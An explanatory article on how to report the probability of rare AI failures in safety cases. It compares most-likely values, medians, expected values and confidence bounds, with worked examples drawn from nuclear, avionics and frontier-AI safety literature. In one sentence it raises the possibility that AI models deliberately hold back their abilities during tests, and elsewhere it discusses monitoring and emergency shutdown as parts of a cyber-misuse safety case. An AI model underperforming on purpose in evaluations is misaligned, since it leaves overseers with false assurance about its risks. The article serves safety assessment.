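# Most likely value or expected value: reporting the probability of rare AI failures in safety cases

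## What is being reported, and which single numbers are on offer?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant or the maker of a flight control system writes one before a major decision. An independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board then decides whether the system may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

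Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases recently. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that a safety case needs objectives for the system to meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI had introduced them by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

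The objective of a safety case may include a number. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential proposal for AI, asks for a rationale that the system is unlikely to cause significant harm, but doesn't quantify "unlikely". Buhl and colleagues sketch a stricter objective, in which the developer has to show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year. No one can observe a system long enough to measure a rate that low, so whoever writes the case will think a range of values possible, but will usually have to report one. The candidates can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the choice among them may determine whether the system passes.

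In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use "failure" to mean that a system no longer performs its intended function. A safety case concentrates on failures that would do severe harm, such as a model giving someone working help with a biological weapon or an AI agent sabotaging the network it should be maintaining. The claims discussed here concern rare failures that the developer has never seen from the system.

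The developer also cannot measure the probability of a rare failure by running repeated trials and counting. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, write that engineers never have both the unlimited representative test cases and the perfect way of judging each result that would let them measure a failure probability as precisely as they liked. AI developers are further from this position than most engineers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the setting for cyber misuse as vast and prone to change, which makes it hard to decide which test cases are representative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that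 the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

### Chance in the system, doubt in the assessor

A sentence such as "this system fails once in 10 million tasks" has two kinds of uncertainty behind it.

One is chance in how the system behaves, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) defines the corresponding probability as the fraction of trials in which the event would occur if equivalent trials went on forever. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances return, but its failures are still a matter of chance because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger them or when those inputs will turn up. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) make this argument in *Confidence*, and it is now widely accepted, though some software experts used to deny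 that programs have a probability of failure at all. AI models often add some randomness. A language model typically picks its words at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can end well one time and badly the next.

Epistemic uncertainty is the assessor's doubt about how large that chance is. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrate the difference with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, while its failure rate is a fixed value that nobody knows exactly. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) stresses that further data will reduce the doubt about the rate but not the variability. In an AI service, chance determines which of tomorrow's requests sets off a failure, and the doubt is about whether the safeguards work as the developer believes.

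The failure probability (engineering texts call it the "probability of failure on demand") is one unknown number, the chance that the system fails in a defined way on one task. Assessors express their doubt about it by spreading weights that add up to one over the values it might have. This spread is the uncertainty distribution. An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability they give to its being true, so their confidence that the failure probability is no greater than some value y is the total weight at or below y. Someone who is "99% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000" has described a single point on the distribution.

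Not everyone accepts using probability to describe ignorance. *Satellite conjunction analysis* reports that aleatory probabilities are generally accepted and only epistemic ones are controversial. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that some authors would use probability only for chance and model ignorance by other means, but it sides with the majority, who see no reason for the restriction. The dispute matters because an expected failure probability is an average over the uncertainty distribution, so it can't be calculated without one.

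### Four ways to turn a distribution into one number

Suppose a company runs an AI service that carries out tasks for customers, and its engineers have an argument that the service is safe. If the argument is right, the failure probability is 1 in 10 million per task. If it is wrong, the failure probability is 1 in 100. The engineers are 90% confident that the argument is right. All these figures are invented, and the two failure probabilities are deliberately far apart. The source of the 90% is realistic, though, because according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, numerical confidence in a case's basic claims will often come from experts' subjective judgement.

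The uncertainty distribution for this service puts a weight of 0.9 on a failure probability of 1 in 10 million and a weight of 0.1 on 1 in 100.

The most likely value is the mode of the distribution. Here it is 1 in 10 million, which has a probability of 0.9.

The median is the value that the failure probability is equally likely to lie above or below. With spikes, no value splits the weight exactly in half, so we add up the weights from the lowest value upwards and stop when the total reaches at least one half. The lowest spike already has a weight of 0.9, so the median is also 1 in 10 million.

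The expected value, or mean, weights each possible value by its probability and adds the results:

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100009

The mean is about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the most likely value. It is also the chance, given everything the engineers believe, that the next task fails. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the failure probability under a sound argument were zero, the mean would still be about 1 in 1,000. The engineers think the actual failure probability is either far lower than the mean or ten times higher, so the mean is not a value they think it might have.

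An upper bound is a value that the failure probability is claimed not to exceed, at a stated confidence. For this service, the bound is 1 in 10 million at 90% confidence, but 1 in 100 at both 91% and 95% (the 95th percentile of the distribution). An upper bound without its confidence is therefore close to useless in a case like this one. Ladkin (2021) observes in *A Simple Calculus of Confidence* that engineers often give estimates without saying how confident they are in them.

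Two spikes keep the arithmetic easy, but an assessor may well prefer a smooth curve. Bloomfield and colleagues use the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows the familiar bell curve, with centre μ and spread σ. On an ordinary scale the result is lopsided, with a long tail towards high failure probabilities. The formulas are short:

- most likely value: e^(μ − σ²)
- median: e^μ
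- expected value: e^(μ + σ²/2)

The three are equal when there is no spread. They separate quickly as σ grows, because the mean is the mode multiplied by 10 to the power 0.65σ². Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that the mean is roughly ten times the mode when σ is 1.2 and roughly a hundred times when σ is 1.7. They also draw several curves that all peak at 3 in 1,000. A fairly narrow one has a mean of 4 in 1,000, and the widest has a mean of 10 in 1,000. The table compares the widest curve with the invented service. The curve's median and 95th percentile come from the formulas.

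| Number reported | Invented AI service | Widest curve of Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 1,000 |
| Median | 1 in 10 million | about 7 in 1,000 |
| Expected value | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 1 in 100 | about 29 in 1,000 |

The most likely value of a smooth curve, unlike the other single numbers, depends on the scale of the axis. Engineers often plot failure probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Redrawing the widest curve as a density over the logarithm moves its peak from 3 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000, which is the median, even though the assessor's beliefs haven't changed. Two people who agree about the system can therefore report "most likely values" that differ by more than a factor of two, and the factor grows with the spread.

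The terms for these numbers can be confusing. In statistics, a point estimate is any single number given as an estimate of an unknown quantity, so an expected value is a point estimate too. When people contrast "the point estimate" with "the expected value", they usually mean the most likely value by "point estimate". "Best estimate" is also ambiguous, because in accounting it can mean either the most likely outcome or an expected value, depending on the kind of obligation.

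### Outcomes, probabilities and losses

The words "most likely" and "expected" can also describe quantities other than the failure probability. Suppose one failure of the invented service would cost $10 million.

The most likely outcome of the next task is no failure, whether the probability of failure is 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The statement "We expect no failure" is therefore true in all three cases and doesn't distinguish a very safe service from a fairly dangerous one.

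The most likely failure probability, 1 in 10 million, describes the system. It is easy to confuse with the statement about the outcome, because both sound like "what will probably be the case". But someone could be sure that the next task will go well and still have no idea whether the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

The expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, as computed above.

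The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the next task that is $10 million × 0.001, about $10,000. Using the most likely failure probability in the same formula would give $1, and the most likely loss is $0. Severity enters only when calculating a loss. Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately consider only the probability of failure, whereas Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that includes a severity in the definition of the failure ("1,000 or more deaths") and then calls for a probability.

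### Per task, per year, per deployment

Each of these figures needs a unit. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, states its targets per demand for some functions and per hour for others. Bishop and colleagues cite a requirement of 1 in a billion per hour for flight-critical avionics, and a target of 1 in 10,000 per demand for the software that was to shut down the Sizewell B reactor in England. These two numbers can be compared only if we know how often the reactor calls on its software.

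Suppose the invented service carries out a million tasks a year, and each task fails or succeeds independently of the others once the failure probability is fixed. If the safety argument is right, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 9.5%. That is nearly a million times the limit in the objective of Buhl and colleagues, even though that limit and the service's failure probability per task are both 1 in 10 million. If the argument is wrong, a failure within the year is practically certain.

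Changing the unit also changes the gap between the candidate numbers. Per task, the expected value is ten thousand times the most likely value. For the chance of at least one failure in a year, the most likely value is 9.5% and the expected value is 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 19%, which is only twice as large. The gap shrinks because a probability cannot exceed one. It remains a factor of ten thousand for the number of failures a year, which has no such ceiling. That number is 0.1 if the argument is right and averages about 1,000 over both possibilities, though an operator would presumably shut the system down long before the thousandth failure.

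Even the most likely outcome can change with the length of the deployment. The service has about an 81% chance of running for one year without a failure. Over ten years at the same rate, that chance falls to about 33%, so the most likely outcome is at least one failure.

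## Which number is the probability that the system fails next time?

The probability that the system fails on its next task, given everything the assessor believes, is the expected value. Suppose 1,000 companies are in the same position as the one with the invented AI service. Their engineers are all 90% confident in their safety arguments, and that confidence is well calibrated, so 900 of the arguments are right and 100 are wrong. Each company now runs one task. On average, the 900 sound services produce 900 × 0.0000001 = 0.00009 failures, and the other 100 produce 100 × 0.01 = 1. The total is 1.00009 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 0.00100009 per task, which is the expected value. No company knows which group it belongs to, so each should give its next task a failure chance of about 1 in 1,000.

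The same reasoning works for a smooth distribution, where f(p) is the height of the curve at the value p:

1. If the assessor knew that the failure probability was p, the chance of failure on the next task would be p.
2. The assessor gives a weight of f(p) dp to a narrow slice of values around p. The chance that the true value lies in this slice and the next task fails is p × f(p) dp.
3. The slices don't overlap, and together they cover every value from 0 to 1, so their contributions add up.

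P(next task fails) = ∫₀¹ p f(p) dp

The right-hand side is the definition of the mean. Bishop and colleagues describe the mean as the number an expert might "plug in" to the safety case of a larger system, because it accounts for both the randomness in the system and the assessor's uncertainty. The most likely value would be the right number only for someone who had already learned that the safety argument was sound.

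For a single task, only the mean of the distribution matters. An assessor who is certain that the failure probability is 0.00100009 would give the next task the same chance of failing as the engineers, who consider two values possible, but their predictions for a long run of tasks would differ.

### Safety integrity levels

Many industries sort failure probabilities into bands. IEC 61508 has four, called safety integrity levels, for safety functions such as shutting down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high, and level 4 is the most demanding. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists the bands on two scales, one for functions that a plant needs at most once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

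| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failure per demand | Frequently needed: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

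If the numbers for the invented AI service belonged to an emergency shutdown system, the most likely value, 1 in 10 million, would be better than level 4 requires. The mean would fall just inside level 2, and the upper bound at 95% confidence would fall in level 1.

The standard defines the levels for rarely needed functions by an "average" probability of failure. Bloomfield and colleagues take this to mean that the assessor should use the mean of the uncertainty distribution. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, because engineers normally understand the average as one over time, with the chance of failure rising between inspections as hidden faults accumulate. Bloomfield and colleagues also found no explicit rule on how confident an assessor must be that a system belongs in its level. The closest was a requirement of 70% confidence for some hardware data and operating histories. In practice,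 they write, people use the levels to indicate confidence as well as failure probability, and expect stronger proof for the higher ones.

Software makes this harder. In the 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the committee accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". These failures come from design mistakes rather than worn parts, and they include software errors. The committee still lets developers claim the target failure probability for a function after meeting all the requirements, so they can make the claim without anyone having formed an uncertainty distribution. The draft covers two classes of AI software, one with additional requirements, and mentions a third only in connection with the hardware it runs on. The third edition should appear in early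 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

### A most likely value in level 2 and a mean in level 1

Bloomfield and colleagues use the levels to show how much an assessor's doubt can matter. They describe the assessor's beliefs with a lognormal curve, partly because a failure probability can't be negative, so when an assessor is very unsure about a small one, the true value could be much further above the best guess than below it. They also expect the curve to fall to zero as the failure probability approaches zero, unless the assessor believes that the system may be perfect. Reactor safety studies often use the lognormal too. When they repeated some of their calculations with another lopsided curve, the gamma distribution, the results changed little.

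The ratio of the mean to the mode comes from dividing one lognormal formula by the other. That leaves e^(1.5σ²), so the centre μ drops out, and taking the logarithm to base ten multiplies the exponent by 0.434:

log₁₀(mean/mode) = 0.434 × 1.5σ² ≈ 0.65σ²

Doubling σ therefore turns a factor of 2 between mean and mode into a factor of 16.

If an assessor's beliefs follow the widest of the curves that peak at 0.003, their most likely value is near the middle of level 2 on a logarithmic scale, but their probability that the system fails on the next demand is the mean, 0.01, which is on the border with level 1. The mean is 3.3 times the mode and the logarithm of 3.3 is 0.52, so σ² is 0.52/0.65 = 0.8 and σ is about 0.9. On this curve, 67% of the weight lies below 0.01, so the assessor is two-thirds confident that the system is in level 2 or better. If they were any less confident, the mean would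 move into level 1. At the 70% confidence that the standard requires for some data, the mean would be only just inside level 2.

A much more confident assessor doesn't have this problem. On the narrower curve with a mean of 0.004, σ is about 0.44 and the assessor is about 99% confident that the system is at level 2 or better.

The peak of a curve depends on the scale of the axis, and the result gets stronger on a logarithmic axis. An assessor who thinks in powers of ten and puts the peak at 0.003 on that axis has a mean of 0.01 while still being about 78% confident in level 2 or better. The model breaks down for very wide curves. With the mode at 0.003 on an ordinary axis and σ at 1.7, about 4% of the weight falls on impossible failure probabilities above one, so the calculated mean is too high.

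Bloomfield and colleagues think these results justify a habit of safety assessors, who may treat a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2 but leaves doubts. A developer who needs level 2 will therefore find it easier to make the case with a system that is most likely in level 3. When a case rests mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a prescribed process, Bloomfield and colleagues would discount the claim heavily, for example by two levels.

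The other remedy is to reduce the doubt. Suppose outside reviewers check the argument for the invented AI service, find nothing wrong, and the engineers' confidence rises from 90% to 99%. The chance that the next task fails drops from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, although nobody has changed the system. Bloomfield and colleagues treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they accept that the number can improve because the assessor has learned something. British safety regulation already has the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a companion principle that assessors should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claimed level is true. Four years later, Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had formally adopted the proposal, though Britain's nuclear safety principles by then required independent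 "confidence-building" checks.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that a developer could start with a provisional level that reflects the initial doubt and raise it after a period of operation. They add that the risk analysis would have to allow for the greater risk in the meantime.

### Twelve experts assess a system

Do real assessors hold such lopsided beliefs? Bloomfield and colleagues ran a trial with 12 experts from several European countries. All of them were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had many years' experience of developing and assessing them. The experts gave their judgements in four phases:

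1. after a 20-minute presentation about a safety-critical system and one of its safety functions, based on a public case study from a European nuclear research project
2. after each had asked for additional information and received whatever was available
3. after a presentation to the whole group of everything that individual experts had received
4. after a chance to discuss their decisions with one another

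Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in level 2 or better, yet their judgements produced a failure probability of 0.01, on the border between levels 2 and 1.

These two figures are compatible because the remaining 10% of the weight can raise the mean substantially. For example, if 90% of the weight were at 0.003 and 10% at 0.073, the mean would be 0.0027 + 0.0073 = 0.01. The lognormal curve that peaks at 0.003 has the same mean at only 67% confidence. The experts seem to have given less weight to high failure probabilities than the model's assessor did, but to have had higher probabilities in mind.

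The trial's main purpose in the paper is to make an asymmetric distribution plausible, and a handful of experienced people is enough for that. It can't establish how common such beliefs are among assessors in general, since it covered only one system and one small group. It also can't establish whether the experts' 90% was justified, which would require an independent measurement of how often the system fails.

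The figure of 0.01 also depends on leaving out the three doubters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them had put the failure probability at 1 in 10. The most common view on the panel would be the same, but the equally weighted average of all 12 experts would be about 0.03. The three doubters would account for more than three-quarters of that average.

### A bound from a single statement of confidence

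An assessor needs a complete distribution to calculate a mean, but Bishop and colleagues note that it is difficult to get even one or two points on it from experts. Often an expert will only say something like "I'm 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000."

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor raised the question of what to do with such a statement. Littlewood (2007) recalls in *Limits to Dependability Assurance* that the regulators were not confident enough in the target failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software-based protection system, but were prepared to accept 1 in 1,000. They licensed the reactor after assessors judged the secondary system to be ten times better than previously thought. According to Littlewood's reconstruction of their informal reasoning, the regulators had some confidence in the stronger claim, so they made only the weaker one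 and treated it as true. He asks what happens to the remaining doubt, such as the other 10% when a regulator is 90% confident.

Bloomfield and colleagues answer by assuming the worst. Call the claim "the failure probability is at most y", and let x be the probability that the assessor gives to its being false, so that their confidence is 1 − x. The assessor hasn't said how the weight is distributed on either side of y. The worst distribution that agrees with their statement puts all of it as far towards failure as possible:

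- A weight of 1 − x lies between 0 and y. In the worst case all of it is at y, and it contributes (1 − x)y to the mean.
- A weight of x lies between y and 1. In the worst case all of it is at 1, where the system fails every time, and it contributes x.

The sum is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. The chance of failure on the next task cannot exceed this sum, whatever the assessor's full distribution is. Since xy is usually tiny, the bound is roughly the doubt x plus the claimed failure probability y.

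For the invented AI service, 90% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10 million gives a bound of about 1 in 10. The mean was only 1 in 1,000 because the engineers also believed that the failure probability would be 1 in 100 if their argument was wrong. An assessor who can defend such a limit gets a less pessimistic bound.

Suppose a larger safety case needs a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the assessor hopes to support it with the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000. Then y is 0.0001, and x can be at most about 0.0009 if the bound is to stay within 0.001. The assessor therefore has to be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Making the claim even stronger hardly lowers the required confidence, which is still 99.9% if the assessor claims that the system is perfect (y = 0).

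Doubt and the claimed failure probability enter the formula in the same way, so each must be smaller than the target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the assessor needs more than 99.999% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely to express such confidence and that nobody would believe them if they did. The limit of 1 in 10 million per year that Buhl and colleagues sketch for frontier AI would require more than 99.99999% confidence.

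If the assessor gives a probability p₀ to the system having no faults at all, the bound becomes x + y − (x + p₀)y. This is hardly lower than before, because p₀ reduces only the contribution of y and leaves x, which is usually the larger part, unchanged.

The bound also depends on which statement the assessor makes. Littlewood lists three that rest on the same evidence, 4,602 test demands without a failure: 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001, 90% confidence in one below 0.0005 and 50% confidence in one below 0.00015. The formula gives bounds of about 1 in 90, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 for these statements. All three come from the same probability distribution, which has a mean of about 1 in 4,600, and the best bound that any statement from it can give is about 1 in 500. Anyone who wants to use the bound should therefore ask the assessor for a statement at very high confidence.

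Bishop and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2007 paper, concede that the bound is too conservative for practical use when it rests only on an expert's initial beliefs. It becomes more useful once the system has worked without failure for a while. They also warn that the bound applies to a single demand, and that the worst-case distribution for one demand may not be the worst case for many.

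In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat probabilistic assessment as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, dialectical examination and residual risks.

### When the most likely value is close enough

A developer can report the most likely value without misleading anyone if the uncertainty distribution is narrow. If the distribution is lognormal and an assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability is within a factor of three of the median, the mean is about twice the most likely value. That difference is small next to the other errors in a safety case. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the probability is within a factor of ten of the median, the mean is about 19 times the most likely value. For a factor of 30, it is about 600 times.

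The two numbers also agree when the distribution has a single peak and is symmetric on a linear scale. If the assessor becomes more confident, such a curve gets narrower but its mean stays the same. But symmetry is a strong claim for a rare failure. The failure probability can't be below zero, so a symmetric curve centred at 1 in 10 million must end by 2 in 10 million. The assessor would have to rule out any chance that the true value is more than twice the best guess.

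The mean can also be lower than the most likely value. If an assessor is 60% confident that the system's failure probability is 1 in 100, and 40% confident that it never fails, the most likely value is 1 in 100 but the mean is 6 in 1,000. The most likely value then overstates the chance of failure on the next task.

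## What happens to the number if the safety argument may be wrong?

Nearly all of the invented AI service's expected failure probability comes from the 10% chance that its safety argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Anyone who wants the probability of the catastrophe itself also has to allow for a flaw in the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

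P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. Suppose the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to have been flawed than sound.

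The correction matters only for very low estimates. If the report had said 10%, the same doubt would hardly change the total. The correction also applies to reports that call a catastrophe impossible, because that conclusion too depends on the argument being sound.

Doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it, and Ord and colleagues accept this objection for risk estimates in general. But when the estimate is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so doubt raises the overall probability. (For an estimate very close to 100%, doubt lowers it.) They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are mistaken and readers should take the report at face value, the estimate would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

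### How often do careful arguments fail?

An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are not retracted.

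Ord and colleagues also cite error rates in simple calculations. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. They conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable" for risk assessments. None of this evidence comes from safety cases, and a rounding mistake rarely overturns a conclusion, but the evidence does make a one in a billion chance of error hard to believe.

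An argument can also fail in its theory, or in the model that applies the theory to the problem. The designers of Castle Bravo, a nuclear device the United States tested in 1954, predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20–40 million years old failed in its theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactivity. In an AI safety case, a bug in a scoring script would be a calculation error, and unrepresentative test tasks would be a model error. Assuming that AI models always show their full abilities in tests would be a theory error if some hold back.

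The paper's main worked example concerns particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists reasoned from natural collisions in space that the probability of this was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. To keep the overall probability below 2 in a billion, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

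The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions for so long, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting the flaw, however, they estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original estimate.

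An unsound argument can have a true conclusion. P(X given not A) is the risk we would estimate without this argument, from everything else we know. Someone with other good reasons to think a system is safe can estimate this risk as quite low.

### Stricter claims and fallback claims

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar reasoning to newly approved aircraft and other critical systems. They split the possibilities by whether the safety claim is true, and leave aside whether the argument for it is sound. Their formula has three inputs:

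- qL ("low") is the failure probability that the safety case claims as an upper bound.
- pL is the probability that this claim is true.
- qH ("high") is the worst failure probability that the assessor considers possible if the claim is false.

The expected failure probability on the next task is then at most

pL qL + (1 − pL) qH

An assessor who can't rule anything out has to set qH to 1, which gives the worst-case bound x + y − xy again. In the paper's example, the assessor is 99% confident in a claim of 1 in a billion and sure that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000 otherwise:

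0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The result is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed value. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Only the first row comes from the paper.

| Safety case | Main claim (qL) | Confidence (pL) | If the main claim is false | Expected failure probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
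| Stricter main claim | 1 in 1 trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Weaker main claim, more confidence | 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 910,000 |
| Fallback claim, certain | 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Fallback claim, 90% sure | 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000 if the fallback is also false | about 1 in 920,000 |

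Making the main claim a thousand times stricter lowers the expected probability of failure by only about 0.01%. A developer can lower it much more by making the claim a hundred times weaker, if that raises confidence in the claim from 99% to 99.9%.

The last two rows use a fallback claim, a more modest claim that the assessor can still defend if the main one turns out to be false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, report that evidence for "even modest levels of safety" can improve the bound during early operation. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the benefit eventually fades because a long record of safe operation rules out the worst possibilities anyway. He says safety analyses often contain material that could support a fallback claim. This material would be unnecessary if the main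 claim were certain, but regulators welcome it, and he thinks they are right to.

Strigini gives the example of newly certified airliners. His figures are the same as those of the invented AI service, so a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight. His example of a fallback claim, 1 in 10,000, would reduce that risk to about 1 in 100,000 if it were certain. The AI company might get the same improvement from a separate monitor that stops 99% of failures whatever their cause.

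The assessor has to judge the fallback claim on the assumption that the main claim is false. Suppose the company's engineers are 99% confident in the fallback claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Any probability above that also exceeds the main claim's limit of 1 in 10 million, so whenever the fallback claim is false, the main claim is false too. The main claim has a 10% chance of being false and the fallback a 1% chance, so if the main claim is false, the engineers can be only 90% confident in the fallback. The expected failure probability is then about 1 in 9,000, roughly ten times higher than if the fallback were certain.

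A fallback argument should avoid the assumptions of the main one. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a tiny black hole that would consume the Earth. The safety analysts first argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge under current physics, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that is wrong too, dense stars would have trapped such black holes and been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can see that they have survived. Each argument covers part of the doubt left by the previous one. Ord and colleagues thought this made the case much stronger, but they still wanted further analysis because the stakes were so high.

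### Seven components of an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues (2025), tries to calculate how confident an AI developer can be in the main claim of a safety case about cyber misuse. Barrett and colleagues use a small fragment, with hypothetical details, of a safety case for the claim that a model lacks the ability to give attackers serious help. The claim in the fragment is that if someone uses the model for a new type of attack, the company will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, the company revises its safety case promptly, and an emergency protocol shuts the model down. It also depends on side-claims, which are conditions for a step of the argument to work, for example that there is no delay between the three stages.

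There are two simple rules for combining confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues give the evidence for the three subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If we ignore the side-claims, the rules work like this:

- The product rule multiplies the confidences: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43.
- The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

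The product rule is exact if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change how likely the others are. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower limit that holds however the claims are related, and it is exact only if no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact for independent doubts. Independent claims are sometimes false together, and the sum counts those cases more than once.

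The fragment has seven components, including its side-claims. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. They conjecture that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. For seven components, the product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule give nearly the same result, because 0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, leaving 95.1%. With 70 components at 99.3% each, the product rule would give 61% and the sum-of-doubts rule 51%.

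Even with 95% confidence in a safety argument, the expected failure probability can be much higher than the claimed one. If a safety case claimed a tiny failure probability with 95% confidence, and the assessor could show that the probability was at most 1 in 1,000 if the argument was wrong, the remaining 5% chance of error means the expected failure probability could be as high as about 1 in 20,000.

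The claims in a real safety case are seldom independent. A company that neglects its monitoring, for example, will probably neglect its emergency protocol too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents built from several components, shows how this affects the product rule. When all the components have to work, the rule is too pessimistic if they tend to fail together. If two claims each have 90% confidence, the product is 81%, but confidence in both is 90% if they can only fail together. When the components are redundant, so that one is enough, the rule makes the system look safer than it is. In the same example, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both fail, when the real chance is 10%. A developer who multiplies failure probabilities to show the value of a backup therefore needs evidence that the backup doesn't share a weakness with the main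 safeguard.

### Why check the logic before calculating?

Barrett and colleagues took both rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, its developers Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls with every level of the argument, so the top claim always ends up with a very low figure, and neither rule takes much account of how the argument works.

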